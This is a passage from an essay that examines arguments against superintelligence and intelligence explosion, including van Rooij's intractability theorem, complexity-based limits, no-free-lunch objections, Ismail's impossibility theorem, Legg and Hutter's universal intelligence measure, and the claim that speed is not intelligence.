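The error comes from using *D* in two senses. In the informal account, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. A learning method could work well on that distribution but fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could solve AI-by-Learning in this sense without solving Perfect-vs-Chance. In the appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work "regardless of the distribution", provided a computer can sample from it efficiently. The proof is then valid, but the problem is no longer about human behaviour. The proof shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

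This objection defeats the theorem as a result about human behaviour. It also undermines the claim that the theorem sets a lower limit on the difficulty real engineers face. The hypothetical engineer, Ingenia, has better data than any real engineer, but has to be able to learn anything a computer can sample, while a real engineer only has to learn how people behave.

### Hard in general, easy in practice

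A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in every case that comes up in practice. Suppose someone has a list of whole numbers and wants to select some that add up to a given total. This problem is NP-hard, and a list of 100 numbers allows about 10³⁰ selections.

But suppose in the lists this person meets, each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 3, 5, 10, 21, 43. To make 58, the selection must include 43, because the other four add up to only 39. That leaves 15. The 21 is too large, and 10 is necessary because 3 and 5 make only 8. That leaves 5, which is on the list. Each number takes one decision, so a list of 100 takes 100 decisions instead of 10³⁰ trials. The general problem is still NP-hard, but this person only has to solve easy cases of it.

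Guerzhoy makes the same point with SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a set of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if each condition involves only two variables. He argues that nobody has shown human behaviour to be a hard case for learning, without claiming that it is an easy one.

The cases behind the theorem are very unusual. Hirahara built them with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long string that looks random. He used these generators as a form of encryption, so a program that lacks enough of the hidden information cannot predict the data. Human behaviour is not generally encrypted. Speakers mostly follow a grammar, and chess players follow the rules of chess, so a learner can find regularities in what they do.

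The limit on program length also matters. Hirahara notes that the perfect program in case 1 computes a linear function. For bits, that means adding up certain positions of *x* and reporting whether the total is odd or even. A learner can work out which positions count from a modest number of examples, using much the same method as for solving simultaneous equations. The resulting program needs about one bit per position, or roughly *n* bits in total, so the hard part must be finding a much shorter program. Ingenia could make these cases easy by buying a little more memory. Cryptographers believe that other functions are hard to learn at any program length, so a theorem about arbitrary distributions could still hold, though it would not be about people.

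### Obstacles to a repaired proof

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. The condition that a computer can sample *D* efficiently excludes very little, since a program that prints ungrammatical gibberish satisfies it. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and her co-authors nevertheless attach importance to this condition, as if it brought the proof closer to real behaviour.

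Another strategy would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so the data might include the results of algorithms that are as hard to learn as a secure cipher. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can carry out *arbitrary* algorithms. Learning might be much easier if the data included their written working, and would probably be easy if it included computer code for the algorithms. Someone could remove all such help and ask a machine to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. Neither a machine nor a person could do that without the key, so we would learn nothing interesting about general intelligence from the machine's failure.

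Any proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best at learning everything, but a method can be very good at learning one kind of thing. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs. Children learn to behave like people from far less data than Ingenia has, with brains that evolution has already shaped for the task. Since Ingenia may use any method, the theorem cannot exclude one with a similarly useful bias. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias for AGI, but notes that nobody has proved that finding one is impossible. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

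Later work in complexity theory considers average cases as well as worst cases, but it doesn't address human behaviour. One learning problem it studies is estimating the length of the shortest program that fits some data about as well as possible. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* proves that, with the right measure of approximation, this problem is hard on average if and only if NP problems are. Nobody has proved that NP problems are hard on average. Even if they are, the distributions that make learning hard might be nothing like human behaviour.

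Existing AI systems are also evidence against the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that, on their view, these systems fail to meet even the theorem's very low bar. This is hard to believe for ordinary conversation. There are about 4 × 10⁷¹ strings of 50 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Even if 10²⁴ of them were sensible answers to some question, a string chosen at random would be one of them less than once in 10⁴⁷ tries. Current language models answer most everyday questions sensibly. The stricter tests that van Rooij and colleagues cite show that AI systems differ from people, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

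Defenders of the argument could reply that such questions are too simple, and that learning becomes impractical only for situations as complex as those people face. That may be so, but the theorem gives no reason to think it. Every situation a person meets has a finite size, and the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as *n* increases without limit, without specifying the size at which learning becomes impractical.

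Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out superintelligence. Ingenia's goal is a program that does what people do, so a chess move that no person would find counts as a failure. AlphaZero became superhuman without copying anyone's games, and a machine that learned by trial and error in science or engineering would not be solving AI-by-Learning either.

### Whether hard problems cap intelligence

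A looser argument from complexity does apply to superhuman machines. Many important problems become much harder as they grow, so a far more intelligent machine might solve only slightly larger problems than people can. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has pointed out that even exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used the argument against a fast takeoff, with examples including chemistry and protein folding. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes Naam at length and replies to him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

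Naam observed that the fastest methods in computational chemistry, which are also the least accurate, need time proportional to *N*² for a problem of size *N*. If designing intelligence were like this, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a machine only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure is √2/2. This assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can design only a machine of intelligence 1, but the team in his example built one of intelligence 2.

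The calculation comes out differently when it starts from what the team achieved. Building a machine of intelligence 2 required overcoming a difficulty of 2² = 4. That machine is twice as capable as the team, so in the same time it can overcome a difficulty of 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The next machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. If the difficulty instead rises exponentially, multiplying by *e* ≈ 2.718 for each extra unit of intelligence, the series approaches about 3.15.

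Naam made a similar point in a follow-up post, using a reader's spreadsheet in which almost every non-linear difficulty made growth level off. He is right that such a model has no runaway. But the spreadsheet defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and its final machines are three or four times as good at that as the entire team that started the process. The model assumes that the team can build a machine better than itself, so it is not evidence that anyone can. Under that assumption, steep difficulty limits how far machines improve but does not keep them at human level. The model leaves out general hardware progress, though Naam says it includes better hardware that the AI designs for itself. Branwen objects that it also assumes fixed resources, whereas a capable machine or its owners could acquire more computers.

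His broader reply is that results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The problem is NP-hard, but programs have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest, a difference too small to matter much to a delivery company.

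Branwen adds that two systems can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently, because complexity theory ignores constant factors such as hardware speed. The benefit of faster hardware depends on the problem. If the work grows as *N*², a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with each added item, the same computer can handle only about ten more items, so for truly exponential problems Branwen's argument has to rely on approximation and easy cases.

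A modest advantage on a task can also have large effects when people or machines compete. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak chess rating of about 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The ratings gap here is large, but the example shows how a player with an edge in single games can become almost certain to win a series.

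Brains offer a rougher comparison, since neuron count is a crude measure of intelligence (elephants have about three times as many neurons as people). By Branwen's figures, a cat has about 760 million neurons, eleven times as many as a mouse, but is not obviously eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion and have transformed the planet. So even if returns to brain size diminish, one species can still become far more powerful than the rest.

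### What AlphaFold showed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models. Anyone who took that result as a guide to practice would have expected computers to make little progress in predicting the shapes of large proteins.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do, in a blind test against structures not yet public. It learned from well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures and compared each new protein with related ones from other species, rather than solving the general problem or simulating the physics of folding atom by atom. Natural proteins are also a special group, because evolution favours chains that fold quickly and reliably, while a random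 chain may have no stable shape.

AlphaFold therefore shows that protein structure prediction can be NP-hard in general without being out of reach for the proteins found in nature. It does not show that every hard problem has a shortcut. Its predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. It also depended on protein structures determined over decades of laboratory work, and nobody has a comparable collection of solved examples for designing more intelligent machines.

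### The difficulty of finding proofs

Mathematics might seem a better case for a limit, because a proof cannot be merely approximate. The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. No algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether a standard formal system proves it. An algorithm can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length by trying every possibility, but this problem is NP-hard.

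Dean and Naibo don't think successes by AI systems count against this. In their view, the methods behind those successes amount to brute-force search and can settle only statements with a simple logical form. That description fits some computer proofs well, such as those that check an enormous but finite number of cases. It fits OpenAI's manuscripts on the zeta function and the Hodge conjecture less naturally.

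Their main claim can still be true, because none of these results gives a fast method for every statement. But human mathematicians have no such method either. They choose problems that look approachable, reuse techniques that worked before and abandon most of what they try. A machine that did these things better would find more proofs than they do, even though neither could find most long proofs.

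## The argument that general intelligence is not a coherent idea

Most of the arguments so far take for granted that "more intelligent than people" describes something, and deny that a machine could ever fit the description. Other critics think the description itself is confused. They make three separate claims:

- Intelligence is not one quantity, so a machine cannot simply have more of it than people do.
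- No mind can be general, because a mind that suits some problems must be unsuited to others.
- "Superhuman at everything" contradicts itself.

### Many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the bottom, human geniuses higher up and future machines at the top. He compares this scale to the ladder of evolution, an old idea that biologists have abandoned. If the scale existed, he argues, someone could rank squirrels, parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because minds combine many different abilities.

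He is right that many such comparisons have no answer, but some do. Suppose a squirrel scores 9 out of 10 for remembering places and 1 for planning, and a person scores 4 and 8. Neither is better overall without a rule for weighing one ability against the other, but a machine that scores 10 for both is better than both of them under any such rule. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best people field by field, so it does not need a single scale.

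Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so specialised designs outperform general-purpose ones. He points out that industrial machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

But trade-offs of this kind hold between designs with similar resources. A superintelligence would have to beat people, not the best specialised machine in each field. A general system with far more memory and computing power than a brain could lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player. It could also run the chess program itself, much as people use calculators. The comparison with industrial machines describes what engineers have built so far and doesn't show that the idea of a more versatile machine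 is contradictory.

Kelly expects artificial minds to be alien rather than superior, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. But aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry more, although birds can land in places that aeroplanes can't. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the limit of intelligence. Programs now play chess and Go far better than the best human players, so people were nowhere near the limit in at least those two games.

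### Circular or mystical definitions

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "general intelligence" means anything. In an exchange of essays that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker calls most accounts of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. The mystical accounts describe an all-knowing power to solve any problem.

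Pinker prefers to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy may be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. Since the goal has to come from outside this ability, he infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He asks why anyone would care whether the best self-driving car was also a good babysitter, and he expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

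A definition can easily avoid the circularity by listing tasks and how well a system must do them, instead of using the word "smarter". *A Definition of AGI* does roughly this with ten cognitive domains and test scores. People can dispute the choice of domains, but that doesn't make the definition circular or mystical.

Pinker's basketball example shows that nobody can judge a strategy without knowing the goal, but not that each goal needs its own intelligence. A player who wants to lose without anyone noticing has to anticipate the other players and know which shots are likely to miss, and the same knowledge would help them win. Working out what leads to what is useful for nearly any goal, which is also why people want general systems. Pinker remarked in 2022 that no one was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use a single language model for both,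 and for programming and translation.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, but he thought one example was enough: a simulation of Einstein's brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original. He argued that if nearly everyone would call that superintelligent, the idea has content, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and world government. He added that without a criterion of intelligence, nobody can say whether the simulation would count as superintelligent.

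Pinker's objection to the example is fair, since a simulated Einstein would not excel in practically every field. But Aaronson then added simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all working together, and that group would cover many more fields. People can also recognise clear cases without a definition. Doctors could tell the living from the dead long before biology was a science, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. Aaronson also expected the engineering question to become much clearer by 2030, partly because people would see whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Language models have since produced them, as shown in OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean proofs.

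A related objection is a trilemma about the word "singularity". In its literal sense, the word means a point where some quantity becomes infinite, which happens in equations but probably never in nature. It can also be a metaphor for a radical change in civilisation, but the evidence does not establish that such a change will happen, because past growth curves fit other futures as well. If the word has neither sense, claims about a singularity are meaningless.

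Water spiralling down a drain illustrates the literal sense of "singularity". In a simple model, the water's speed is *c*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre and *c* is a constant, so the speed at the centre would be infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, but the model correctly predicts that it moves about ten times as fast one centimetre from the centre as it does ten centimetres away. Similarly, a forecast of very large but finite growth is meaningful. Claims that use the word metaphorically are coherent but weakly supported. Good's argument and Bostrom's definition do not use the word.

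### No free lunch

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He wrote that we know this from the "no free lunch" theorem. In his view, an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. (The essay also circulates as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the title used by the Lifeboat Foundation.)

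David Wolpert proved several theorems of this kind in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. One version concerns learning from examples:

*Let X be a finite set of questions and Y a finite set of possible answers. Averaged over all functions from X to Y, every learner answers a fraction 1/|Y| of the questions it has not yet seen correctly.*

Here |*Y*| is the number of possible answers, so 1/|*Y*| is the success rate of blind guessing. Similarly, in a version for search problems, all methods that avoid checking the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all functions.

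Suppose each day is either dry or wet, and a forecaster sees two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts a change.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | "Same again" | "Change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry | dry | wet | wrong | right |
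| dry | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | wet | right | wrong |

Each forecaster is right four times out of eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever the first two days were like, the table contains one history with a dry third day and one with a wet third day.

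Now suppose the weather never changes two days in a row, which excludes dry-wet-dry and wet-dry-wet. In the six histories that remain, "same again" is right four times and "change" only twice. The theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the forecasters' situation, because it gives equal weight to all eight histories, including the two that never happen.

With longer histories, the average is even less informative about any world with regularities. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of a thousand dry or wet days. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of 900 bits or less, so they can produce fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ of these records. This means that fewer than one record in 10²⁹ has enough of a pattern for a program to shorten it by a tenth. Nearly all the others are noise, from which nobody can learn anything, and they dominate the average.

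Aaronson was annoyed by Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial. Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of

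(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails this is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. Whatever the coin's bias, the rule soon finds it. If the coin is fair, the rule settles close to one half and loses very little.

A person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule. When a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a probability of one third on every toss, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss. Among worlds with the kinds of patterns ours has, Laplace's rule works in more than the fixed rule does, and a person works in more than Laplace's rule does, though none of the three does well in every conceivable world. This is a good sense of "more general", and it is the only one that forecasts of superintelligence require.

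The theorem would also prove too much. Erik Hoel, whose essay *superintelligence is a free lunch* makes an argument like Chollet's, notes that people would do badly across all possible problems. Everything else would do equally badly, so by that standard a physicist is no more intelligent than an octopus or a tossed coin. Performance across all possible problems therefore cannot be what anyone means by intelligence.

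Chollet's other evidence is a thought experiment. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would learn to control eight arms or survive for long. Yudkowsky accepts that the parts of the brain that control movement may be narrowly specialised. But people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for, and he expects that a person at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot. People have also walked on the Moon. To get there, they only needed to find regularities that hold on the Moon as well as on Earth, not to cope with every possible universe.

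In a December 2017 blog post responding to Chollet, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history. But he disagreed with Chollet about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use its results, such as computer simulations, to make further discoveries. Barak did not discuss the theorem, and his point that existing tools can speed up discovery does not require any of them to be general in the theorem's sense.

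### Chollet's later view

Chollet has since made generality central to his account of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He created the ARC series of tests, the latest of which is ARC-AGI-3, to measure this kind of learning. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) summarises his position as being that most progress in AI had been on specific tasks such as chess, and that a truly intelligent system would have to handle general ones. This is compatible with his 2017 essay only if "general" means general across the problems people might face, not across all possible problems. On that reading, the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out general intelligence.

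Chollet now doubts superintelligence for a different reason. He argues that if intelligence is efficiency at learning, it has a maximum, because no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. He thinks people are already close to that maximum. He accepts that machines will have advantages such as speed, larger working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

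Learning efficiency plausibly has a maximum, but the claim that people are near it needs separate evidence. Even if Chollet is right that they are, this would not rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is a matter of performance. A machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person could study every field, remember all of it and work on many problems at once. External tools close only part of the gap between people and such a machine. Someone with a notebook still has to find the right page and read it, and someone who plays chess with a computer's help plays at the computer's level only by letting it choose the moves.

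### A machine that never loses

The claim that "superhuman at everything" contradicts itself also has a theorem behind it. Mehmet Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that under certain conditions no superhuman AGI can exist. He considers contests in which a person and a machine play a game repeatedly and swap roles, and one outperforms the other by earning more on average. He calls an AGI superhuman if it meets three conditions:

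1. It outperforms the person in at least one game.
2. The person never outperforms it in any game.
3. Human experts never judge its strategy to be below average.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. *Access* means that the person can read the machine's source code and so knows its strategy. *Rationality* means that the person chooses the best response to that strategy. *Freedom of the Mind* means that the machine cannot copy the person's brain or predict what the person will do.

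Ismail's counterexample is the centipede game. In one version with ten turns, two players alternately choose whether to continue or stop. Whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 dollars, and the other player gets *t* − 1. If neither player stops, the first gets $12 and the second gets $10.

On turn 10, the second player gets $11 by stopping and $10 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player, foreseeing this, should stop on turn 9 and take $10 rather than $9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so if both players follow it, the first player stops immediately and gets $2, and the second gets nothing. In experiments with long games of this type, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity and earn much more.

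A machine that always stops at once would therefore be below average and fail condition 3. So the machine must usually go on for a while, and the person can read in its code when it plans to stop. Suppose it moves first and plans to stop on turn 7. The person stops on turn 6 and gets $7, while the machine gets $5. Then they swap roles, and the machine plans to stop on turn 8. The person stops on turn 7, for $8 against $6. Over the two games the person earns $15 and the machine $11, so the machine fails condition 2. (Ismail also considers machines that choose partly at random.)

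The person wins here because they can read the opponent's plan and keep their own secret. Anyone whose plans were exposed could lose, however intelligent they were. Ismail says that a superhuman AGI may exist if any one of his three assumptions fails. He presents the result as a reason to make AI research widely accessible and to regulate the digital copying of brains, not as proof that nobody could build one.

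The definition is also wrong about what counts as failure. A machine that always stopped immediately would earn $2 over the two games, and so would the person playing against it. Nobody would outperform this machine, yet it would earn less than a fifth of the $11 the other machine earned. In games where both sides can gain, a player may do very well and still earn less than the other side.

The contradiction depends on condition 2, which disqualifies the machine if it loses a single game. If the condition required the machine only to outperform people in practically all games, losing one centipede game would not matter and the proof would fail. Bostrom's definition has this weaker form. So do ordinary comparisons of intelligence, since people are considered more intelligent than squirrels despite the squirrel's memory for acorns.

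### A formula for general intelligence

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined a model of what general intelligence would consist of. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed one fifteen years earlier. They start from an informal idea close to Pinker's own, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, π, interacts with an environment, μ, by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. The rewards from any environment add up to at most 1, and *V*(π, μ) is the total that the agent can expect. Its universal intelligence is

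Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ *V*(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2⁻ᴷ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an intelligent person does not expect 58.

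Suppose the only environments were two easy games, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, and chess, with 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.6 and 0.4 in the easy games and nothing at chess scores 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a basic learning program, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

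This formula answers all three claims. It combines many abilities into one number, though someone has to choose how much each ability counts. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to it because it does not weight all environments equally. It also has a maximum without contradiction. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score by choosing the actions with the best expected results, even though it will sometimes lose.

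The measure has serious defects as a test. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, and AIXI is uncomputable too. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well people would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher. The formula therefore does not support Chollet's view that people are near the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

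The deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the example, another language might describe chess in 1 bit and the easy games in 11 and 13 bits. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.0003, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

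In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from one fixed way of behaving leads to zero reward forever. With suitable reference machines of this kind, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

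This result gives critics of general intelligence some support, because it means the formula does not rank all minds neutrally. But some rankings hold whichever language is chosen. All the weights are positive, so an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in one, always has the higher score. A machine that was better than people in practically every field would not quite meet that condition, but it would rank below them only if the chosen language put most of the weight on the few fields where people were still ahead.

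## The objection that faster is not smarter

Bringsjord criticized forecasts based on computing speed in a 2022 podcast interview with Mind Matters, a website published by the Discovery Institute, an American think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. He said people have long predicted that AI will exceed human intelligence simply because hardware keeps getting more powerful, and he thinks such forecasts reflect "some kind of fetish" for physical speed. In his view, it has been clear since Leibniz, in the seventeenth century, that moving information quickly is easier than finding the process the hardware should run and describing it rigorously enough for a machine to run it.

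Bringsjord combines this complaint with his theorem about computational classes into a dilemma. If no machine can build one of a higher class, then machines can surpass people only by getting faster. But he argues that nobody judges thinkers by their speed. Aristotle wrote the first works on logic, and nobody cares whether his great insight took him a month. Picasso painted very fast and Rembrandt may have needed months for a masterpiece, but that doesn't make Picasso the better painter. Proust could spend a long time on one sentence. With both class and speed ruled out, Bringsjord says he has no idea why respectable people expect a singularity.

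He names only one forecaster, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a second would match a human brain, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when a thousand dollars would buy that many. The objection applies even more directly to the speed explosion, which involves only speed. Hanson made much the same objection to it in 1996.

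The objection is less fair to Kurzweil, who made a separate forecast for software. He expected researchers to have good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, mainly from studying the brain. Bostrom also treated hardware and software separately in 1998, when he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Either of them may have been too optimistic about software, but neither thought that fast hardware would become intelligent by itself.

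### What the dilemma leaves out

Machines can also improve by running a better process, without changing class or getting faster. In its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, the chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It searched about 10,000 times more slowly than Deep Blue but played at a comparable level.

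The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, credits every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 to better ways of confining the search to promising moves. "Every" is too strong, because the same program also plays better on a faster computer. But the phone's victory supports Bringsjord's claim that finding the right process matters more than speed. It also undermines his dilemma, because if finding a good process is the hard part, a machine that found a better process for designing machines would be improving in the way Good described.

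Bringsjord's examples of Aristotle and Proust concern finished work. People judge a finished book by its quality, but speed affects which books get finished. Proust died in 1922 before he had finished revising his novel, and its last three volumes came out after his death. If he had written ten times as fast, he could have completed the revisions and started another novel. It hardly matters whether Aristotle needed a month or a year for his logic, but he could not have produced it if he had needed five hundred years.

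In the same interview, Bringsjord also assumes that speed matters. He challenged a machine to turn a sentence into a short story "instantly", and he agreed that the man in Searle's Chinese room has to work fast. If the man took a century over each reply, nobody outside the room would think they were having a conversation.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, illustrates the objection with an example adapted from Vernor Vinge: "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". In an extract from his later book *2062*, published by Scroll.in, he adds that the dog would still dream of chasing squirrels and sticks, and that its thoughts would come sooner but probably not be much deeper. Walsh also quotes Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh argues that human intelligence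 depends on years of experience, which a faster clock may not be able to replace.

Mind Matters News' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* illustrates the objection with two computers that solve *x* + 2 = 5 by trial and error. A supercomputer tries only negative numbers, so it will never find the answer, however fast it runs. A pocket calculator counts up from 0 and finds the answer on its fourth attempt. The article accepts that the supercomputer would win if both machines ran the calculator's program, and that speed helped Deep Blue because its program suited chess.

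But the article then claims that speed brings no progress towards humanlike intelligence. It argues that general solutions to tasks such as recognising images as well as people do, or playing any given game better than they do, would require solving the halting problem. People recognise images without solving the halting problem, so a machine that only has to match them does not need to solve it either.

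Walsh doubts that machine intelligence will undergo runaway exponential growth, but in the same 2016 paper he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. His dog example is therefore an argument against relying on speed alone, not against superintelligence.

One of the replies in Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) is that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. This is true of people, but it shows little about machines. Pinker noted in another exchange with Aaronson that digit recall is a standard part of IQ tests, and that a few lines of code have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any person since the 1970s. Nobody concludes from this that those programs were more intelligent than people.

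Yampolskiy also questions Walsh's claim that the dog couldn't learn chess. He notes that trainers have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that people can recover from severe brain damage. He suggests that with thousands of years of training, a dog might play a decent game. But a human brain's recovery from damage does not show that a dog's brain could do the same. Yampolskiy admits that nobody can settle the matter without an accurate simulation of a dog. Walsh's confidence is also an untested intuition, though most people share it.

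A better reply is that the speed explosion starts with machines that already do the work of human engineers, so the relevant case is a faster engineer rather than a faster dog. Walsh's example also creates a problem for Bringsjord. If speed cannot turn a dog into a chess player, people must differ from dogs in something other than speed. Bringsjord's theorem doesn't show that this is a difference in computational class, since an ordinary program can play chess. So a machine could have more of at least one kind of intelligence besides speed.

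### When speed becomes ability

Yampolskiy's most useful example is the Intel 286, an old computer processor that was too slow to recognise live speech. He says the same processor can do it if it runs fast enough. In tasks with a deadline, a correct answer that comes too late is a failure, so more speed can turn failure into success without changing the method.

Speed can also create ability through repeated attempts. Suppose that a program has a chance *p* of solving a problem each time it tries, that its attempts are independent, and that a reliable check shows when it has succeeded. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

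1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A computer that is a thousand times faster can make a thousand attempts in the time a slower one takes to make one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the fast computer will almost always succeed and the slow one will nearly always fail, although both run the same program. Someone who saw only the results would think the fast computer was far more intelligent. But speed doesn't help if the chance is zero, as with the supercomputer that tries only negative numbers and perhaps Walsh's dog.

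The result depends heavily on the check. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If about 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, about 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers also pass, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong, however fast the computer is. Programs can check a formal proof very reliably and can often test whether code works, but nobody has a comparable check for a great novel. A thousand attempts should therefore help much more with mathematics than with writing like Proust.

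The attempts also have to be independent. A program that solves 1% of a set of problems may have a small chance of solving each one, or it may always solve the same 1% and never solve the rest. In the second case, a thousand attempts at each problem will still solve only 1% of them. The average success rate is therefore not enough to predict how much extra speed will help.

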